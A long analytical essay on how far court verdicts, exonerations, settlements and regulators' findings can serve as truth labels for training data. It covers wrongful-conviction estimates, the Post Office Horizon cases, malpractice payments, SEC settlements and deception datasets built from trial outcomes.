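That percentage understates the share who were innocent. Some prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two, while the average capital exoneration took about ten years. More than a third of the prisoners had left death row because a court or governor changed their sentence, usually to life in prison. Their chance of exoneration then fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, presumably because lawyers and judges turned to more urgent cases. Only 10 of the 117 exonerations began after the threat of execution was gone.

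The researchers therefore asked how many prisoners would be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study early. The method counts each person only for the time they were under observation. If n people remain on death row at a given moment and d of them are exonerated, the share not yet exonerated is multiplied by

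1 − d/n.

Repeating this at each exoneration, and subtracting the final product from 1, gives the estimated share who would eventually be exonerated.

Suppose 100 people are on death row and one is exonerated in the first year. Fifty of the others then have their sentences reduced, and one of the remaining 49 is exonerated in the second year. Dividing the two exonerations by the original 100 people gives a rate of 2%. Survival analysis gives 1 − (99/100 × 48/49), or about 3%, because it doesn't count the 50 who left death row as people who would never have been exonerated.

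For the real prisoners, the method gives an exoneration rate of 4.1% after 21.4 years on death row (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). If the same share of all 7,482 were innocent, about 307 people were wrongly convicted. Removing the 117 known exonerations from a dataset of these convictions would still leave about 190 false "guilty" labels.

The calculation assumes that people who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay, which probably isn't true. Courts and governors often reduce a sentence when they doubt the person's guilt, so innocent people are likely to be more common among those whose sentences are reduced. They are likely to be less common among those executed, because lawyers and officials check a case most carefully as the execution date approaches.

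To see how much this mattered, Gross and colleagues assumed that none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated, and that prisoners whose sentences were reduced would have been exonerated at twice the 2.2% rate for the whole group. This gave an estimate of 4.4%. The estimate stays at or above 4.1% as long as the rate for prisoners with reduced sentences is at least 1.77 times the group average, or about 3.9%. A rate that high seems plausible, but no one has measured it.

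Some exonerated people may be guilty, and Gross and colleagues knew of one such case, which had already been reclassified. If 10% of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.7%, and if 20% were, it would fall to 3.3%. The researchers think this error is smaller than the opposite one, in which innocent people never prove their case, so they call 4.1% a conservative estimate. That is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about how well the legal system finds its own mistakes.

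The estimate may understate the error rate for capital murder convictions that did not lead to a death sentence. Interviews with jurors show that lingering doubt about guilt is the best available predictor of a life sentence. Gross and colleagues infer that innocent people must be more common among defendants sentenced to life than among those sentenced to death. They do not extend the result to other crimes, partly because police and prosecutors may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary.

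### Testing old samples and asking prisoners

DNA testing can check a conviction without relying on an official to change their mind. Between 1973 and 1987, a forensic scientist in Virginia taped small pieces of swabs and cloth into her case files. When most of these cases went to trial, nobody could test the samples for DNA. After the samples were found years later, the state sent them to a laboratory, and the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, studied the results.

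In *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* (2017), Urban Institute researchers started with 430 convictions in cases involving sexual assault, of which only 231 had usable results. In 29 of those 231 (12.6%), the DNA did not match the convicted person and the rest of the file suggested that the mismatch pointed to innocence. Weighting the usable cases to better represent all 430 lowered the estimate to 11.6%.

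This study's main strength is that the scientist saved the samples before anyone knew which convictions were in doubt, so lawyers and innocence organizations had little influence on which cases the laboratory tested. But testing could not settle nearly half the cases. If all 199 of those convictions were correct, the false conviction rate would be only 6.7%. Weighting can adjust only for differences that appear in the records, such as the type of crime.

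A DNA mismatch doesn't always prove innocence, because the sample may have come from the victim's partner or a second attacker. The researchers had to judge from the case files, which were sometimes sparse, whether they could rule out these explanations. DNA testing can also miss a false conviction. If a man admits having sex with a woman and the dispute is about consent, his DNA will match whether or not he is guilty.

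These were also old cases, from a time when prosecutions for rape by a stranger often depended on an eyewitness's identification. A DNA test today would clear many of the same suspects before trial, so the Virginia rate is likely too high for modern convictions of this kind. The rate may still be relevant to training data, because collections of court judgments go back many decades.

In *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners* (2019), Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway surveyed people who had recently entered state prison in Pennsylvania about the crimes they had been convicted of. They estimated that about 6% of the convictions were false, with rates ranging from about 2% for drunk driving to about 40% for rape.

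The 6% figure is surprisingly low, since many people would expect nearly every prisoner to claim innocence. Most respondents may have accepted their guilt because telling a researcher the truth couldn't lengthen their sentences. The figure for rape is much harder to believe. Some men may have denied the crime because it carries a heavy stigma even in prison, and others may have sincerely but wrongly believed that the victim consented. A survey can measure what prisoners say about their guilt, but not whether they are right.

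The survey covers guilty pleas and less serious crimes, which the death row study and the Virginia samples mostly miss, but it leaves out everyone who received probation, a fine or a short stay in a county jail.

### Cassell's much lower estimate

Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, argued in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* (2018) that the usual estimates are far too high. He puts the rate at 0.016% to 0.062%, a range that includes Scalia's 0.027%. At the top of that range, about one conviction in 1,600 would be false.

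He reached it by combining the error rate at trial, the ratio of false convictions at trial to false guilty pleas, and the share of cases that end in a plea. Suppose, for example, that 1% of trial convictions are false, that 5% of all convictions follow a trial, and that there is one false guilty plea for every five false convictions at trial. False trial convictions then make up 0.05% of all convictions and false guilty pleas another 0.01%, for a total of 0.06%.

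So a very low overall rate is compatible with a fairly ordinary error rate at trial. Raising the trial error rate from 1% to 4%, while keeping the other two numbers the same, would raise the total to only 0.24%. The total depends almost entirely on the assumption about pleas, because they make up 95% of convictions. In the example, only about one guilty plea in 9,500 is false. If the true rate were one in 100, the total would be about 1%, even if the trial error rate stayed the same.

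The weakest part of the argument is taking the ratio of false guilty pleas to false trial convictions from known exonerations. That ratio is accurate only if officials discover both kinds at similar rates, which is unlikely because people who plead guilty usually give up most of their rights to appeal and rarely have a lawyer afterward.

Cassell's objections to the higher estimates are stronger. He argues that capital murders and rapes from before DNA testing are unusual cases in which mistakes are especially likely, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to convictions in general. Gross and colleagues had already said much the same about their own figure. Cassell also objects that an exoneration doesn't prove innocence. This is correct, but the simulations described above suggest it would not change the death row estimate much. Even if a fifth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty,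 the rate would still be more than 50 times the top of Cassell's range.

| Estimate | Convictions covered | How the researchers identified errors | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | US death sentences, 1973–2004 | Official exoneration | At least 4.1% |
| Urban Institute | Virginia cases involving sexual assault, 1973–1987, with stored samples | DNA tests and case files | 11.6% |
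| Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway | People entering Pennsylvania state prisons in the 2010s | Prisoners' own accounts | About 6% |
| Cassell | US convictions in general | Calculation from earlier estimates | 0.016% to 0.062% |

Only Cassell's estimate is meant to apply to convictions in general, and it depends on a number that nobody has measured. The other three cover serious crimes or people in prison, while most American convictions are for minor offenses. An average of the four would not describe any real group of cases. A builder with a dataset of murder verdicts could reasonably start from an error rate of a few percent, but there is no good starting point for a dataset of shoplifting pleas.

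### Guilty pleas in Harris County

Experiments show that innocent people sometimes accept plea deals. Drug cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, provided a rare chance to check real pleas against physical evidence. Police there arrested people for possessing what looked like illegal drugs, often after a quick roadside chemical test. Many pleaded guilty within days, before the county's laboratory had examined the material.

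The laboratory in Harris County kept testing after defendants pleaded guilty, although in many places the laboratory would have stopped because a plea ends the case. It found that some of the material contained no controlled substance. The prosecutor's conviction integrity unit, which reviews doubtful convictions, then worked to clear the people involved.

The Registry's report for 2024 says that the county cleared "nearly 200" people of drug possession in the four years up to 2016, while its report for 2025 says "nearly 140". By either count, scores of people had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs when the substances they had were not drugs.

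This is a much better check than most exonerations provide, because the laboratory tested the material whether or not the defendant claimed to be innocent. These cases also show that a guilty plea can be false without the defendant lying, since someone who buys a bag of powder on the street may believe it is cocaine. Other defendants presumably knew they had done nothing wrong but pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

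The Harris County cases don't provide an error rate, because the Registry's reports don't give the number of pleas the laboratory checked. But they make the very low rate in the example above hard to accept for drug cases. If one guilty plea in 9,500 were false, it would take more than 1.3 million pleas to produce 140 false ones, far more drug cases than one county handles in a decade. Cassell was mainly answering claims about violent crime, so these cases don't refute his estimate, but they do show that false pleas can stay hidden until someone runs a routine test.

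For labeling, it matters whether a guilty plea came before or after the laboratory result. A plea entered after a laboratory confirmed the drug has independent support, while one entered earlier has only the defendant's word and a roadside test behind it. The court record may describe both convictions identically.

### The Post Office convictions

The Houston errors came from many separate arrests, whereas in the UK a single computer system led to hundreds of convictions. The Post Office began testing Horizon, its new accounting software, in 1996 and introduced it across its branches in 2000. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to repay any money the accounts showed as missing. Faults in Horizon caused the accounts to show some shortfalls that did not exist.

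The Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, and public prosecutors brought other cases, on charges including theft, fraud and false accounting. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and subpostmasters had no practical way to examine the records of the system's faults. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting because the Post Office offered to drop a theft charge.

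This structured error is especially misleading because the convictions looked like independent confirmation that subpostmasters were stealing. The defendants lived in different towns and appeared before different judges and juries. Suppose that five courts each have a 10% chance of wrongly accepting that Horizon is reliable. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they all rely on the same assurances from the Post Office, it could be as high as 10%. Adding more of these convictions to a training set would only strengthen the false pattern that a shortfall on Horizon means someone took the money.

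A group of 555 people, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court severely criticized the Horizon software and the Post Office's conduct. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. It dismissed three other appeals because it thought those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures. The judges had to decide whether each conviction was "unsafe", which is not the same as finding the person innocent, but they did consider the evidence in each case.

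That process was slow, and many people had died or distrusted the courts too much to appeal. In some cases the records no longer existed. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which came into force on May 24, 2024, and that day quashed all the remaining convictions that met its conditions. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) summarizes the five main conditions, which concern the date and type of the offense, whether the person worked in a post office, whether the alleged offense was connected with that work, and whether the branch used Horizon.

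None of the conditions depends on whether the person took any money. The government accepted that this would clear some guilty people, according to *Wrongful Post Office convictions to be quashed through landmark legislation* (2024). The Law Gazette reported that Kevin Hollinrake, the minister responsible, told Parliament the law was "likely to exonerate a number of people who were, in fact, guilty", but that this was "a price worth paying". He also called it the "least worst option", according to the Institute for Government's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*. People who want compensation must sign a legal statement that they did not commit the crime. The statement has some value as evidence because signing a false one could have serious consequences, but it is still only the person's own word.

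The Act also leaves some convictions in place for reasons that have little to do with guilt. It doesn't apply where the Court of Appeal has already rejected an appeal or refused permission to bring one, so a subpostmaster who appealed and lost remains convicted, while someone convicted on similar evidence who never appealed is cleared. The Act also excludes the Department for Work and Pensions' prosecutions of about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes the delay in reviewing those cases.

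By January 10, 2025, the Ministry of Justice had identified 2,108 convictions that the Act had quashed in England and Wales, affecting 582 people. A minister's letter of December 2025 put the number of people at 611, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). Another 390 people did not qualify, including 101 whom the courts had already cleared. The Scottish Government found that a separate Scottish law had quashed the convictions of 64 more people.

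Even identifying the convictions was difficult. The Ministry of Justice began with 944 records from the Post Office and public prosecutors, 46 of which lacked enough information to trace a conviction. Officials then searched police, court, tax and Post Office databases and found them inconsistent with one another. A dataset builder working from published reports would be even less likely to find every label the Act changed.

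Replacing each "guilty" label with "innocent" would also be a mistake. Many of the people convicted were honest, but the Act treats everyone who meets its conditions the same way, so reading it as a finding of innocence would label some thieves as honest. Without evidence about the individual branch, the best label for "this subpostmaster stole from the Post Office" is "unknown". It is much safer to label "Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing" as true, because the High Court examined the software itself with the help of experts.

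A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has published only the first volume of its report, in July 2025. That volume focuses on the harm to victims and on compensation. *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, in The Independent, reports the inquiry's conclusion that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. The article puts the number of people "wrongly prosecuted and convicted" at around 1,000. According to another Independent article, the inquiry stated more carefully that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted during the period it examined. The first article's wording treats all of those convictions as false, and a model could easily learn that version from the news.

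By mid-November 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume of its report. The remaining five will give a history of the Horizon system from its origins. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they were still "some months away" and that he would publish them together.

### Mistaken acquittals

There is no comparable body of evidence on acquittals. Convicted people have a strong reason to look for new evidence, and may have decades in prison to do it, but a wrongly acquitted defendant is better off leaving the case alone. In the United States, the constitutional rule against double jeopardy generally prevents prosecutors from retrying defendants for the same offense after an acquittal, so police have little reason to keep investigating. England allows such retrials for some serious crimes if new and compelling evidence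 appears, but they are rare.

The best available figure is still Bruce Spencer's estimate that 32% of acquittals in four American court systems were wrong, and researchers have no set of retested cases to compare it with. Labels based on acquittals also lack a reliable minimum number of errors, which exonerations provide for convictions.

The Virginia project tested samples only from cases that ended in conviction. Researchers could learn more by testing stored samples from trials that ended in acquittal. Some results would be ambiguous, for the same reasons as in Virginia, but a match between an acquitted man and a sample from a victim he said he had never met would be strong evidence that the acquittal was a mistake.

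## Settlements, malpractice payments and regulators' findings

Researchers have no set of acquittals that were later retested, but they have something close to that for civil claims. In one large study, doctors reviewed medical malpractice claims, both paid and unpaid. Only 15% of the claims had gone to a verdict. Anyone who wants labels from civil disputes or regulators will often have to work with settlements.

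### Why an innocent defendant may pay

Suppose shareholders sue X for inflating its revenue, and X is sure that it did nothing wrong. Let D be the damages X would owe if it lost, p the chance that a court would wrongly find against it, and T the extra cost of a trial compared with settling. Then:

expected cost of a trial = pD + T,

so X saves money by paying any settlement smaller than pD + T.

If the damages would be $50 million, the chance of losing is 5% and a trial would cost an extra $3 million, X gains by settling for anything less than $5.5 million. Even if X were certain to win, settling for less than $3 million would be cheaper than a trial. A guilty defendant makes the same calculation with a higher chance of losing, so innocent and guilty defendants may both settle.

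Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, point out that executives have another reason to avoid a verdict, since the insurance covering a company's directors and officers does not pay out if a court convicts them. All the alleged frauds in their data ended in settlements. They excluded a handful of cases in which the company paid $3 million or more but seemed to have settled to avoid bad publicity.

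The size of a settlement can help separate strong claims from weak ones. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that shareholder lawsuits that settle for less than about $1.5 million to $2.5 million are on average frivolous, because the money does little more than cover the lawyers' costs. They therefore ignored settlements below $3 million. This removes the smallest nuisance payments, but X, in the example above, would be innocent and still willing to pay well over $3 million.

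### What a court may infer from a settlement

Federal Rule of Evidence 408 stops either side from using a settlement or settlement offer to prove or disprove the disputed claim. If X pays one group of shareholders $5 million, a second group cannot use that payment as evidence that X inflated its revenue. The rule also covers most of what people say while negotiating. Lawyers can still mention a settlement for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased because the defendant settled with him.

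The committee note gives two reasons for the rule. Someone may offer money to end a dispute rather than because their case is weak, and people negotiate more freely if their offers can't be used against them later. A dataset builder has no negotiations to protect, but a payment made to end a dispute is as misleading in a dataset as in a courtroom. According to the note, this concern depends on the size of the offer. A defendant who pays $5,000 to end a $1 million claim probably wants to be rid of it, while one who pays $900,000 probably expects to lose.

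Settlements may therefore still contain information about what happened, despite Rule 408. To measure how much, someone has to examine the same claims independently.

### Malpractice payments checked by doctors

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 claims that five American insurers had closed, mostly between 1995 and 2004. The claims concerned surgery, childbirth, medication, and missed or delayed diagnoses. Doctors spent an average of 1.6 hours per claim reading the insurer's file and the medical records. They decided whether the patient had suffered an injury, then rated the evidence that a medical error had caused it from 1 to 6. A rating of 4 or more, meaning that an error was more likely than not, counted as an error.

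Suppose a builder labels the statement "a medical error injured this patient" as true if the claim led to a payment and false if it didn't. The table compares those labels with the reviewers' judgments. It leaves out nine claims that alleged only a failure to get informed consent and two on which the reviewers made no judgment about error.

| Reviewers' judgment | Paid (labeled "true") | Not paid (labeled "false") |
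|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 653 | 236 |
| Injury without error | 145 | 370 |
| No injury | 6 | 31 |
| Total | 804 | 637 |
| Labels that disagree with the reviewers | 151 (19%) | 236 (37%) |

Overall, payment matched the reviewers' judgments in 73% of claims. But the reviewers found an error in 62% of claims, so a builder who labeled every claim "true" would have matched them that often without using the payment data. As with the criminal verdicts in Spencer's estimates, the negative labels are much less reliable than the positive ones.

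The study gives little support to the idea that verdicts make better labels than settlements, even though a court has weighed the evidence. Among claims with an injury, the reviewers found no error in 22% of those the plaintiff won at trial (11 of 50), and an error in 33% of those the defendant won (52 of 158). The equivalent figures for claims that ended out of court were 18% and 41%. These differences may not mean much, because the number of trials is small and the paper's tables differ slightly on how many the plaintiffs won. The claims that went to trial may also have been harder to judge. Still, a builder would probably not gain much accuracy by keeping only the claims that reached a verdict.

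### How far to trust the reviewers

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgments, some of which will have been wrong. As a check, a second doctor reviewed about a tenth of the files without knowing the first doctor's opinion. Studdert and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether an error had occurred was 0.63 overall, 0.80 for surgery and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. Payment labels for diagnosis claims are therefore particularly hard to check.

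Spencer's formula for judges and juries can be used to estimate roughly how accurate the reviewers are from how often they agree. If reviewers find an error in 63% of cases, a kappa of 0.63 means that two of them agree about 83% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each is right about 90% of the time. Correcting for these mistakes would raise the estimated accuracy of the payment labels from 73% to about 79%, provided that the mistakes were also unrelated to who got paid.

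That last condition is doubtful, because the reviewers could see how each claim had ended. The researchers could not practically remove the outcomes from the files, so they told the reviewers to ignore them. But a doctor who knows that an insurer paid $500,000 may find it easier to see an error. This would make payments look more accurate than they are, so the true figure could be above or below 73%.

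Some of the disagreement comes from cases that are hard to judge. Insurers paid 84% of claims in which the reviewers thought an error was virtually certain, and 19% of those with little or no evidence of one. They paid 61% of the close calls in which the reviewers thought there was an error, and 52% of those in which they thought there wasn't. Based on these percentages, leaving out the close calls would lower the error rate of the "false" labels from 39% to about 29% among claims with an injury, but would lower that of the "true" labels only from 18% to about 17%.

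The cost of going to trial probably explains only some of the payments for claims without an error. Defending a claim cost an average of $112,968 at trial and $42,015 otherwise, so settling saved about $71,000 in defense costs. Plaintiffs won 11 of the 117 claims without an error that reached a verdict, with an average award of about $326,000, so the risk of losing added about $31,000 to the expected cost of a trial. On these averages, an insurer that was sure no error had occurred would pay up to about $102,000 to settle, but the average payment for claims without an error was $313,205. A few very large payments may have raised this average, but insurers may also have thought they had a much higher chance of losing some of these cases.

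Payments for claims that involved an error were larger, averaging $521,560. A label that records only whether the insurer paid omits this difference.

The figures of 19% and 37% may not apply to other malpractice claims. The sample included an unusually large share of academic hospitals, and its claims led to payment more often than seems normal nationally. Studdert and colleagues found that the share of claims without merit that led to payment ranged from 16% to 59% in earlier studies, many of which were smaller or limited to one specialty or hospital. Also, the reviewers were looking for medical error, which is similar but not identical to negligence.

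The study covers only patients who made a claim, and most people injured by negligent care never do. A builder who assumes that a doctor with no claims against her has made no errors is therefore relying on even weaker evidence than an unpaid claim.

### SEC settlements without admissions

SEC settlements are easier to mistake for findings of fact than malpractice payments are, because they usually come with a detailed official account of the alleged misconduct. The company agrees to the terms in writing, and then either a judge enters a consent judgment or the SEC issues its own order. Most companies do not admit the allegations.

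Judge Jed Rakoff objected to this practice when he refused to approve Citigroup's $285 million settlement in November 2011. According to The D&O Diary's *Second Circuit Vacates Judge Rakoff's Rejection of SEC's Citigroup Settlement* (2014), the SEC had accused the bank of misleading investors when it marketed collateralized debt obligations, which are investments backed by bundles of debt. Subject to Inquiry's *Second Circuit Vacates Judge Rakoff, Clarifies Standard of Review for Consent Decrees* (2014) reports Rakoff's view that a court cannot tell whether a settlement is fair if the defendant admits nothing. His worry is reasonable, since $285 million might be far too little for a serious fraud or far too much for an innocent mistake. He also thought there was an "overriding public interest in knowing the truth", according to JD Supra's *Judge Rakoff Reversed by Second Circuit*.

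The appeals court that overruled Rakoff in 2014 held that a judge should check that a consent judgment is fair and reasonable and would not harm the public interest, according to Burr & Forman's *Second Circuit Reverses SDNY In SEC-Citigroup Settlement Case*. Rakoff then approved the settlement, complaining that the ruling had left him "with nothing but sour grapes" (Edwards). A judge's approval of a consent judgment is therefore not evidence that the judge believes the allegations or has even looked into them.

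Until May 2026, companies settling with the SEC had to promise not to publicly deny its allegations. The SEC introduced this no-deny rule to avoid giving the impression that it was punishing people for things that hadn't happened. Its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (May 18, 2026) explains why it dropped the rule. If a company broke the promise, the SEC could only ask to reopen the case, and it knew of no occasion on which it had done so. Social media had also made it harder to tell public denials from private ones. Most other federal agencies, including the Department of Justice, had no such rule, and dropping it would allow the SEC to settle with people who refused to make the promise.

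The rescission also shows how little a settlement proves. The SEC acknowledges that when it settles, it gives up the chance to get findings of fact and conclusions of law. It also points out that it brings a case only after an investigation indicates that someone has broken the law or is about to. A settled order is decent evidence because it reflects the judgment of investigators who have seen the documents, but no jury or independent judge has tested that judgment against the company's defense.

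So if X settles an accounting case today, the order supports the statement that the SEC accused X of inflating its revenue and that X accepted a penalty. It does not establish that X inflated its revenue or, unless it includes an admission, that X agrees with the SEC's account. The wording can obscure this because when the SEC issues a settled order itself, it usually calls its account "findings". It usually explains in a note that these are based on the offer of settlement and do not bind anyone else, but a program that extracts sentences from the order could easily miss the note.

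Some settlements include admissions, and the SEC can still negotiate for them. In some cases the defendant has also pleaded guilty to, or been convicted of, a crime involving the same conduct. These cases provide better evidence for a label, but that evidence comes from the admission, plea or verdict rather than the settlement.

The end of the no-deny rule slightly changes what a builder can learn from a company's public statements. According to an article in the National Law Review, a company can now settle and immediately announce that it disagrees with the allegations and paid only to avoid the cost and distraction of a lawsuit, though a false statement could create a new legal problem. A denial may therefore be weak evidence in the company's favor. Silence may now be weak evidence against the company, although it meant little under the old rule.

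### When a company contests the case

If a company refused to settle a fraud case before 2024, the SEC could seek penalties either in federal court, where the defendant could have a jury, or in its own in-house proceedings. In-house, the SEC's Division of Enforcement prosecuted the case, and the SEC's commissioners or an administrative law judge employed by the SEC found the facts. They could rely on hearsay and other evidence that a federal court would exclude. A court reviewing the decision had to treat the findings of fact as "conclusive" if the record contained enough evidence to support them.

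The SEC used this process against George Jarkesy, an investment adviser it accused of misleading investors in two funds that had raised about $24 million. It alleged that he had misrepresented the funds' strategies, lied about who their auditor and main broker were, and inflated their value to collect higher fees. An in-house judge ruled against him in 2014, and the commissioners issued a final order in 2020 with a $300,000 penalty.

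The US Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. It did not decide whether Jarkesy had misled anyone. It is therefore more sensible for a builder to treat the SEC's original finding as the view of an agency that acted as both prosecutor and judge than to change "Jarkesy misled investors" from true to false. Changing the label would be the same mistake as reading an acquittal as proof of innocence.

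In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited a report that the SEC had won about 90% of its contested in-house cases and 69% of its cases in court. He took this as evidence that the in-house process favored the agency. He may be right, but the figures don't show how many findings were wrong. The SEC chose where to bring each case, so the two sets of cases probably differed, and a high win rate could also mean the agency chose its cases carefully.

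*Jarkesy* probably matters less for recent SEC findings than for older ones. The SEC had already been filing nearly all its contested cases in federal court since 2018, according to Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Decision in SEC v. Jarkesy Limits the SEC’s Ability*. A dataset that goes back before 2018 will contain decisions from both systems, so its builder should record which system produced each finding.

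Some other agencies can still issue penalties without a jury, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, had decided that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect their customers' location data. It set penalties of about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. The Court upheld the procedure because the orders do not force anyone to pay. If a company refuses, the government has to prove its case to a jury, and at that trial "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all", according to the Court's official summary.

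An FCC order of this kind is therefore closer to a formal accusation than to a verdict, even though the agency uses words such as "determined". A company may still pay, for much the same reasons that people settle. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that companies must weigh the cost of a trial and damage to their reputation. It also reports that one brief in the case listed at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures, so builders could face this problem in findings from several agencies.

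### Fraud that nobody finds

A builder training a model to recognize fraud also needs examples of honest companies. Choosing companies that have never faced an enforcement action or a serious lawsuit can mislabel fraudulent ones as honest. For years, this method would have mislabeled Bernard Madoff's investment firm, even though the SEC had received six substantive complaints about him, as Dyck and colleagues point out.

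They estimated how much fraud stays hidden by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. After the Enron scandal in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also began to examine those companies closely. The researchers assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's clients. In that case, the share of frauds that normally come to light equals

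(rate of fraud found at other companies) / (rate of fraud found at Andersen's former clients).

They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies, counting misconduct that began before the scrutiny and came to light by the end of 2003. The ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on how they measured misconduct. Their best estimate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). This estimate combined accounting corrections with frauds that auditors helped to expose, because new auditors were most likely to catch these.

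In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 gives the paper's main estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud in any given year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%).

The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies seems reasonable. By several measures of suspicious accounting, they showed no sign of extra fraud before the scandal, and when the researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, they found no significant difference. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is probably false. If it missed some, the share of frauds that normally stay hidden is higher than the estimate of two-thirds.

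The estimate depends on the method. Using the ratio for securities lawsuits alone, 0.47, would lower it from 10% to about 7%. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues concluded that only a quarter of frauds come to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. Other researchers using different methods, including a survey of finance chiefs, have mostly estimated between 10% and 18%, though they did not all define misconduct the same way.

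A more basic problem for truth labels is that the estimate itself relies on settlements. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that only a court can establish intent, and none of their cases reached a verdict. If a fifth of the settlements came from innocent companies, roughly as with the malpractice payments, and the ratio stayed the same, the estimate would fall from 10% to about 8%. Their definition of fraud is also broad, and includes a lawsuit against the auction house Sotheby's for failing to tell shareholders that much of its revenue depended on illegal price fixing, although its accounts broke no accounting rules.

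Even so, the estimate gives a rough idea of how reliable the "honest" labels would be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 large companies are committing fraud in a given year and 33 of them eventually get caught. Of the other 967 companies, 67 are also committing fraud, so if all 967 were labeled "honest", about 7% of the labels would be wrong.

With a 7% error rate, the labels are mostly right, but only because most companies are honest. The absence of a finding is weak evidence of innocence because it lowers the chance that a company is committing fraud only from 10% to 7%.

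The labels would be much worse for the broader claim that a company's accounts are accurate. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of large companies misstate their accounts in an average year, excluding clerical errors, though many of these misstatements may be minor. Only 13.5% of companies misstate their accounts and later correct them. If a builder labeled all the other companies' accounts "accurate", about 31% of those labels would be wrong.

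These errors also follow a pattern. Lawyers have less reason to sue a small company, because it has less money to pay them. An estimated 29% of securities frauds at smaller companies came to light, compared with 47% at large ones. The SEC also lacks the resources to pursue every fraud. From 2001 to 2014 it issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while shareholders filed about 220 class actions. A model trained to treat every company without a release as honest could therefore learn which companies the SEC tends to pursue, rather than which ones commit fraud.

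## Classifiers trained on court and regulatory outcomes

Researchers have trained classifiers on legal outcomes for more than a decade, which gives some evidence of what a model learns from them. Some are meant to detect lies in testimony or fraud in company accounts, and others to predict how a court will rule. Most are much simpler than a modern language model, but they learn from labels in the same basic way. Many match their labels well, but it is hard to determine why.

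### From a guilty verdict to a lie

The best-known dataset of courtroom lies comes from the University of Michigan. *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) presented 121 video clips of 56 people, with an average length of 28 seconds. The researchers labeled 61 clips as deceptive and 60 as truthful. They wanted real lies because people asked to lie in a laboratory have little to lose.

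If a jury found the defendant guilty, the researchers usually labeled clips of the defendant, and of testimony in the defendant's favor, as "deceptive". They labeled clips of other witnesses "truthful" if police investigations supported what the witnesses said. A few defendants have clips with both labels because they denied the crime but also answered questions about facts that the police had verified. The researchers also labeled as truthful statements by exonerated people, taken from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners.

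Inferring from a conviction that someone lied in a particular clip requires several assumptions. Suppose a jury convicts a company director of fraud, and a clip shows him testifying. The label "deceptive" is right only if the conviction is correct, he says something false in the clip, and he knows it is false. If he is guilty but spends the 28-second clip accurately describing the layout of his office, he isn't lying. If a colleague sincerely but mistakenly gives him an alibi, the colleague's testimony is still labeled "deceptive".

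A false conviction can also produce more than one bad label. The innocent defendant's denial is labeled "deceptive", and the story of the witness who framed him may be labeled "truthful" if the police believed it. From that trial, the classifier would learn to treat signs of honesty as signs of lying, and vice versa.

Each clip has one label, even if the speaker says several things. In one of the paper's sample transcripts, a man denies any part in a woman's disappearance and then explains when he called someone else about it. The clip is labeled deceptive, and that label covers both his denial and his account of the call.

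*LegalEye* adds many more clips to the Michigan collection and goes further by labeling a clip deceptive if it shows someone accused of a crime talking about an unrelated subject and a court finds that person guilty. The stated reason is that a guilty person who makes normal conversation is hiding guilt. A clip of a convicted defendant truthfully describing her children could therefore be labeled deceptive. The paper itself describes its labels as reflecting "a legal outcome rather than a verified truth indicator".

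Later papers describe the Michigan labels in different ways. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which used the clips to test language models, guilty verdicts indicate deception, while not-guilty verdicts and exonerations indicate truthfulness. That rule treats an acquittal as proof of honesty. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) instead states that the police had verified the testimony and that this let the dataset's creators label it objectively. A developer who read only the second description would think the labels much more reliable than they are.

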